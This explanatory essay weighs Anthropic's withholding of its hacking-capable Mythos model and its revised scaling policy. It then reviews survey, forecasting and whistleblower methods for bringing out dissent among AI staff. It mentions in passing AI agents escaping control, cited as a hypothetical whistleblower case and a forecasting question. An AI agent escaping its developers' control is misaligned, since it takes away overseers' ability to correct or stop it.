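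Outsiders can also look at how competitors behave. Axios reports that OpenAI, too, gives unrestricted access to comparable hacking models only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the AI Security Institute's forecast for hacking skills. Anthropic's caution would look exaggerated if OpenAI had sold an equally capable model without restrictions and nothing bad had happened. OpenAI's similar restrictions make it less likely that Anthropic's were just a stunt. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have copied a policy that had worked well for a competitor.

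### Promises Anthropic changed or may have broken

Another good test is whether a company has kept its earlier promises, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It said in April that it would offer a model like Mythos to everyone once it had better safeguards, and it did. But in February it had dropped its best-known safety promise.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who said the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In an interview quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense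 to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might change its commitments for this reason. It had revised the new policy three more times by the end of May.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff began using Mythos. No public evidence shows that Anthropic dropped the promise because Mythos would have forced it to pause, though the timing may lead a suspicious reader to that conclusion. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low with Mythos, but a reader who already distrusts the company has little reason to rely on that judgement.

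The February change also makes the April decision less reassuring. Kaplan argued that Anthropic shouldn't stop alone while others overtake it. In April it did hold back alone, but Mythos had outperformed every other model in the institute's simulated attack, so Anthropic was unlikely to lose its lead by waiting. The decision shows that Anthropic will delay a product when it is ahead, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a competitor were ahead.

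Anthropic may also have broken the new policy within weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* makes two complaints:

- The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of the risks when it "publicly deploys" a much more capable model. It published one on 7 April, but its launch partners had been using Mythos for weeks. The author thinks this was probably a breach, although the policy doesn't define public deployment.
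- The policy also gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significant extra risks. Anthropic published 42 days after staff began using Mythos. The author is unsure whether this was a breach, because the policy sets no deadline for making that determination and leaves "significant" undefined.

Neither complaint is good evidence of greed, because Anthropic had no obvious way to make money by publishing late. The author thinks the details matter mainly because they suggest whether the company can follow its own checklist. If it can't, outsiders should be less confident in its promises, even if everyone there is sincere.

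Critics also doubt that anyone could make Anthropic's leaders keep those promises. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors and is meant to protect its mission from commercial pressure. But part of the agreement with investors is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those directors could dismiss the chief executive. Some early backers also believed, after talking with Amodei, that Anthropic wouldn't push the limits of what AI can do, which it now does regularly. Anthropic employees have replied that this was a strategy at the time and never a formal commitment. Either way, people who expected Anthropic to stay behind its competitors have a reason to want its promises in writing.

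### Would a good motive make it the right decision?

Even if leaked emails showed that Anthropic's leaders withheld Mythos only to save computing power, the programmers who maintain OpenBSD would still have fixed a 27-year-old flaw before criminals could use Mythos to find it. Those who maintain the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, would still have fixed several more.

Even if the emails showed that the leaders thought only about safety, they could still have made a mistake. Their restrictions excluded thousands of smaller organisations, such as hospitals and local councils, that might have used Mythos to check their own systems. The restrictions also let one private company decide whose software got attention first. And a sincere company can be wrong about its safeguards, as the US government thought had happened with Fable.

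To judge the decision itself, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed before other models could find them, and how much harm came to organisations that had to wait. Thompson judged the decision separately from Anthropic's motives. He suspected the company of using fear as marketing, but still supported giving Mythos to defenders first. In a later article, he found the company's sincerity more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions can use them to justify almost anything.

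## Which methods bring dissenting expert views into the open?

Anthropic's staff know more than any outsider about why the company withheld Mythos, but an outsider who emails them about it will probably get either no reply or a copy of the press release. Psychologists and political scientists have developed better ways to find out what people in a group think, though they have seldom tried them on people who work on AI. Each method deals with a particular obstacle. For example, a secret ballot helps someone who is afraid to speak, but not someone who has already adopted the first speaker's view.

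### Fear of exposure

A secret ballot is the simplest remedy when experts hide their disagreement out of fear. The group agrees on the exact question, everyone votes in writing, someone with no stake in the result counts the votes, and the members see only the totals.

The committee that sets American interest rates provides good evidence that privacy matters to experts. Until 1993, most of its members didn't know that staff kept full transcripts of their meetings. After that, they knew the public would eventually read what they said. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced fewer objections to the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that newer members conformed more but also came to meetings better prepared. A committee that keeps its discussions private to hear more dissent may therefore lose some of the benefits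 of publicity.

A secret ballot protects voters only if there are enough of them. In a safety team of five, everyone knows how everyone voted if the result is a unanimous yes, and if one person votes no, the manager can probably guess who it was.

Anonymous surveys reach more people. O'Donovan and colleagues ran theirs partly because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the public debate about AI, and a survey gives everyone's views equal weight. But respondents may be identifiable even if a survey doesn't ask for their names. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff asks each of them for their team (25 options), grade (4) and year of joining (5). That makes 500 combinations, with an average of ten people in each, and some combinations will describe only one person. Survey designers can avoid this problem by asking for fewer details and publishing nothing about groups smaller than about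 ten.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns staff know of, what stops them speaking up and which channels they could use. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and every question is optional, including the one about where they work. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the study.

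AIWI has to check that respondents really work at these companies without learning who they are. It does this in four ways:

- It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of who is answering.
- It looks for odd behaviour, such as someone jumping around the questionnaire.
- It asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer.
- Afterwards, it removes responses that contradict themselves.

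These checks should stop most casual impostors, but they are weaker against a former employee who remembers the trivia or a manager who wants to make the company look good. They may also worry the people AIWI most wants to hear from, because AIWI promises to collect no metadata (information about how and when someone responds) but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. As a stricter alternative, someone both sides trust could check each person's work badge and hand out a random code, without recording who got which.

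AIWI has promised a report, but published figures from this survey are hard to find. The report should show how much people hold back and why, though it may include less about what staff think of AI risk, since that isn't the survey's main subject.

*List experiments* are designed for people who don't trust any promise of anonymity, because nobody has to answer the sensitive question directly. To find out how many employees at AI companies think their company should stop training more capable models, researchers randomly split the employees into two groups. The first group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I published a paper this year", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The second group does the same with the sensitive statement added to the list.

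If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.2, the difference must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% agree with it. Nobody can tell which individuals those are. The cost is precision. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1:

- Standard error of the difference: √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1
- 95% interval: 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 10% to 50%

From 400 people's answers, the researchers can conclude only that between a tenth and a half of staff want to stop. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take more than 6,000 people. With 14 people, the size of CaML's private panel, the margin would be over 100 points either way, making the estimate less reliable than a guess.

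The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. It doesn't protect someone who agrees with everything, since an answer of five reveals their view on every statement. Designers therefore include some statements that most people will reject. Chupilkin (2026) did this in *Hidden Topics*, in list experiments on chatbots instead of people. He also used "The Sun rises in the West" as the extra statement to check whether a longer list raised the count by itself, and it didn't. A survey of employees could include the same check.

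An older method, *randomised response*, needs fewer people than the list method. Each person privately rolls a die. On a one they answer yes whatever they think, on a six they answer no, and on any other number they tell the truth. A yes might therefore mean only that the person rolled a one. If 40% of people say yes, about 16.7 points of that are forced. The other 23.3 points come from the two-thirds of people who answered truthfully, and dividing 23.3 by two-thirds gives an estimate of about 35% who hold the sensitive view. With 400 people the margin is about 7 points either way, compared with 20 for the list method. With 50 people, the margin for randomised response is about 20 points.

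Researchers can seldom check the accuracy of these methods, because they don't know the true answer. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) did so by comparing what people said about their vote in Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure with the official result. The indirect methods all came closer to that result than a direct question did. Randomised response had among the smallest errors, along with *endorsement experiments*, which test whether people like a policy more or less when they hear that a particular group supports it. This is strong evidence, but it comes from one vote in one state.

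Direct questions may be good enough most of the time. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, analysed 30 years of list experiments and found that fear of being judged usually distorted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. In the example with 400 employees, a direct question has a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points, and a list experiment is more accurate on average only if fear distorts the direct answers by about 10 points or more. Someone with two million dollars of shares at stake might hide more than the average respondent in those studies. Still, researchers surveying a few hundred AI staff should probably ask them directly and concentrate on making the promise of anonymity believable.

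### Hearing others too early

Collecting estimates privately doesn't help if the experts have already influenced each other. Suppose five experts privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, which averages 21%. They then speak in turn, and each gives a number halfway between their own estimate and the average of what they have heard so far. If they speak in order from least to most worried, the group averages 12%. If they speak in the opposite order, it averages 37%, about three times as high, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

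The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, brings out dissenting views by having experts write down their estimates and reasons separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for several rounds. In an early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first, and a little over twice as high by the last round.

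That convergence doesn't show that the experts got closer to the truth. Gene Rowe and George Wright compared studies in which the right answer was known. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to experts who have held a position for decades.

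Evidence also suggests that seeing other people's answers can do harm, even when the answers are anonymous. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times. Between rounds, some of the students saw what others had answered. Their answers moved closer together, which made them look more certain, but the group's average didn't get more accurate to justify that certainty.

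The *IDEA protocol* is a newer version that tries to keep the range. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion about why they differ.
3. Each expert privately estimates again.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

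In the discussion, experts look for evidence that others missed and for differences in how they read the question. The facilitator doesn't push them to agree. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. When compared with the actual results, pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones.

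To show whether the discussion helped, a version about AI risk would have to use questions that resolve soon, such as how many companies will report an escaped agent next year. On extinction, it can only show how far apart people are and why, which is still useful. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 hardly changed anyone's estimate, but it did bring the disagreement into the open.

Both methods fail when the coordinator treats agreement as the goal. Some Delphi studies stop once a set share of the panel agrees, which encourages outliers to give in so that the study can end. Publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones would expose this. It would also help to ask people who moved whether a particular argument changed their mind or they just didn't like being the odd one out, though some won't know, as Asch's subjects didn't.

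### Knowledge that only a minority has

Averages and majority votes can hide the views of people who know something the others don't. To find these views, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. Their method then picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

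Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it's the big city they have heard of. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. So people overestimate how many will say yes.

Suppose 60% of a group say yes, but on average they predicted that 75% would. The rule picks no, although most people said yes, because no got 40% of the answers when people expected 25%.

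To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people say yes to questions of this kind when yes is right, and 60% say yes when no is right, because the same misleading clue fools most of them. People who aren't sure which answer is right will predict that somewhere between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share will be higher than they predicted if yes is right, and lower if no is right. In both cases, more people choose the right answer than predicted.

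Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists had to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

The rule suits these questions because somebody in the group can already have good evidence about the answer, but nobody has such evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The rule also picks one answer from a list, and a "yes" or "no" isn't much use to someone deciding how to treat a 5% risk.

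People can also mispredict their colleagues' views for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, most didn't expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. The surprisingly popular answer was therefore "not within five years". That could mean the people with longer timelines knew something, or only that people with short timelines talk more, and the rule can't distinguish between these explanations.

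Asking people to predict their colleagues' answers is still worthwhile. If the predictions are far from what the colleagues say, the group may be showing pluralistic ignorance, and the researchers can simply publish both numbers.

### Nobody to argue the other side

A group with no dissenters can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the group's plan whether or not they believe what they are saying. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than relying on an unchallenged expert recommendation.

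A sincere dissenter seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of several kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view, and the group knew it. The groups with a sincere dissenter still came up with more and better solutions.

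Nemeth's explanation is that people don't take role-played dissent seriously. They know a devil's advocate will keep making the same arguments whatever they reply, so they have no hope of changing the advocate's mind and little reason to examine their own view. Someone who actually disagrees and is willing to be unpopular for it is harder to dismiss. This fits Asch's finding that a single dissenter, even one who was wrong, made it easier for others to say what they saw.

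Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked groups to choose between candidates when the facts in favour of the best one were spread among the members, a setup called a hidden profile. Groups whose members initially preferred different candidates chose the best one more often than groups that initially agreed. This was true even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate, because members who disagreed kept talking and shared more of the facts.

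An AI company that wants its launch plan challenged should invite somebody who thinks the launch is a mistake. This is harder than asking a loyal colleague to argue against it. A sincere dissenter can still be wrong, and the group may dislike them and stop inviting them. The experiments used students in short meetings, who didn't have to keep working with the dissenter afterwards.

When no real dissenter is available, a group can try a *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. They spend a few minutes writing down why, then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. At an AI company, the leader might say, "It's a year from now, and the model we approved today has broken into a hospital's computers. What did we miss?" Someone who would have looked disloyal for predicting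 this can now explain how it could happen, because the whole group has been asked to.

Researchers in a 1989 experiment counted the reasons people gave for an event without checking whether those reasons were right, yet Klein cites it as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In a later test by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people judged a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than a list of pros and cons did, but that is an improvement only if the plan was worse than they had thought.

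A premortem identifies possible problems but not how likely they are. A team could list 40 ways to fail and launch anyway, with everyone feeling they have dealt with the doubts.

### Dissent that gets lost in the final text

Even when experts disagree openly in a meeting, their report may not mention it. The best-documented complaint of this kind is about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarises climate research. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The upper figure in the previous report was 88 centimetres, so a casual reader would conclude that scientists had become less worried.

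In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a range for future sea-level rise that left out any future speeding-up of the ice flowing off Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. The panel noted the omission in its report, but people can easily quote the range without that caveat. In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* the same year, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala argued that the panel's search for consensus had pushed this uncertainty out of view. They wanted the panel to give more space to rival models, the range of expert judgements, and unlikely but severe outcomes.

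When experts publish only what they all accept, they leave out what they disagree about most. In this case that was the worst outcome, which matters a great deal to anyone building a sea wall. The panel has since changed its practice somewhat. In its 2021 report it still gave a likely range, but added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose second edition came out in February 2026, has a similar problem. Its first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. That is better than reporting a single compromise view, but readers can't tell how many experts hold each position. A private poll of the contributors,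 with the results in one chart, would show this.

Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published a chart that shows each official's interest-rate forecast as an unlabelled dot. Readers can see whether the forecasts cluster or split, but not who made each one. The same format would show a split among AI experts that the median of their estimates can hide.

A minority report of the kind Dang recommends lets dissenters explain their reasons, which dots can't show. But they usually have to sign it, which brings back the fear that a secret ballot removes. A single eccentric could also get as many pages as 50 colleagues, but stating how many people support each report deals with that.

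There is little evidence on whether these methods lead to better decisions. The case for them rests mostly on examples like the sea-level one, which critics noticed because something had gone wrong.

### Penalties for speaking

All these methods depend on somebody wanting to ask. If an AI company prefers not to know about its employees' doubts, or not to let anyone else know, employees have to raise them without being asked. In the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a promise not to retaliate against staff who speak out, an anonymous way to warn the public and regulators, and a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets (New York Post, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

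The letter also says that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Those protections mostly cover people who report that their employer has broken the law, but many of the things that worry AI researchers are legal.

A dismissal can also silence colleagues when the reason for it is unclear. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who suspect retaliation may keep quiet even if they are mistaken.

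California was the first state to respond. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. Large companies must also offer an anonymous way to report, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If an employee shows that retaliation probably happened, the company has to prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. That helps in cases like the executive's, because an employee can only guess at the company's reasons.

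But the law is narrow. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may not be covered. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must also threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expects a model to help criminals steal $300 million would need another legal basis for protection. In *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, Khalid (2026) reports that internet freedom advocates think lawmakers weakened the law so much that it no longer protects whistleblowers effectively.

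The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. That standard has covered federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents would escape and had warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

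Koch founded AIWI, so he is assessing laws he campaigns for. In the article he co-wrote, he calls Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and says its defining feature is that it covers dangers that aren't yet illegal. He also sees three significant gaps in the federal proposals.

Congress hadn't passed the AI whistleblower bill by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce it.

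Other proposals could help or hinder open dissent. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported in June that a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included whistleblower protections. According to Trahan's office, cited in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft's safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state laws on the most advanced models, including California's. Employees would benefit only if the federal protections were stronger than the ones they replaced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

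AI companies differ in how they treat whistleblowing. Anthropic's draft of a federal law would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblowing.

The first of these laws is less than a year old, so nobody can yet show that they get AI employees to speak. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large frauds at American companies and found that 82% of the employees who exposed one under their own name lost their job, left under pressure, or had their duties changed. They also found that money made a difference. Employees uncovered 41% of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can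 claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Grassley's bill would reduce the risk of speaking but offers no reward for it.

Speaking up can also have large effects. AIWI, a campaign group, has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other technology companies. In one of them, safety reports to regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. Campaign groups tend to pick cases where a warning had an effect, so the collection doesn't show how often that happens.

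Whistleblower laws also protect only one kind of dissent. They cover an employee who tells a regulator that a model is dangerous, but they don't help a researcher who thinks her colleagues exaggerate the danger and fears being shunned for saying so. An anonymous survey is more likely to capture her view.

### Choosing a method

The group sizes in this table are rough. Those for the two indirect survey methods come from the calculations above, and the rest are judgements about the smallest group for which each method makes sense.

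| Method | Obstacle it removes | Smallest useful group | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Fear of exposure | About 10 | Moderate: publicity reduced dissent among interest-rate setters |
| Anonymous survey | Fear of exposure | About 10 in each subgroup reported | Moderate: direct answers are usually off by less than 10 points |
| Randomised response | Distrust of anonymity | About 400 for a margin of 7 points | Moderate: close to the real result in one referendum |
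| List experiment | Distrust of anonymity | About 400 for a margin of 20 points, over 6,000 for 5 | Moderate: many studies, few checks against the truth |
| Delphi and IDEA | Influence before judgement | About 5 | Fairly strong on accuracy, weaker on preserving dissent |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Neglect of minority knowledge | About 20 | Good for facts, weak for long-range forecasts |
| Sincere dissenter | Absence of opposition | 3 | Moderate: laboratory groups only |
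| Devil's advocate | Absence of opposition | 3 | Moderate: better than no challenge, worse than a sincere dissenter |
| Premortem | Absence of opposition | 3 | Weak: lowers confidence, with no proof of better plans |
| Minority report | Loss of dissent in the final text | 2 | Weak: arguments and single cases |
| Published distribution | Loss of dissent in the final text | About 10 if anonymous | Weak: arguments and single cases |
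| Whistleblower protection | Penalties for speaking | 1 | Moderate for rewards in fraud cases, none yet for AI |
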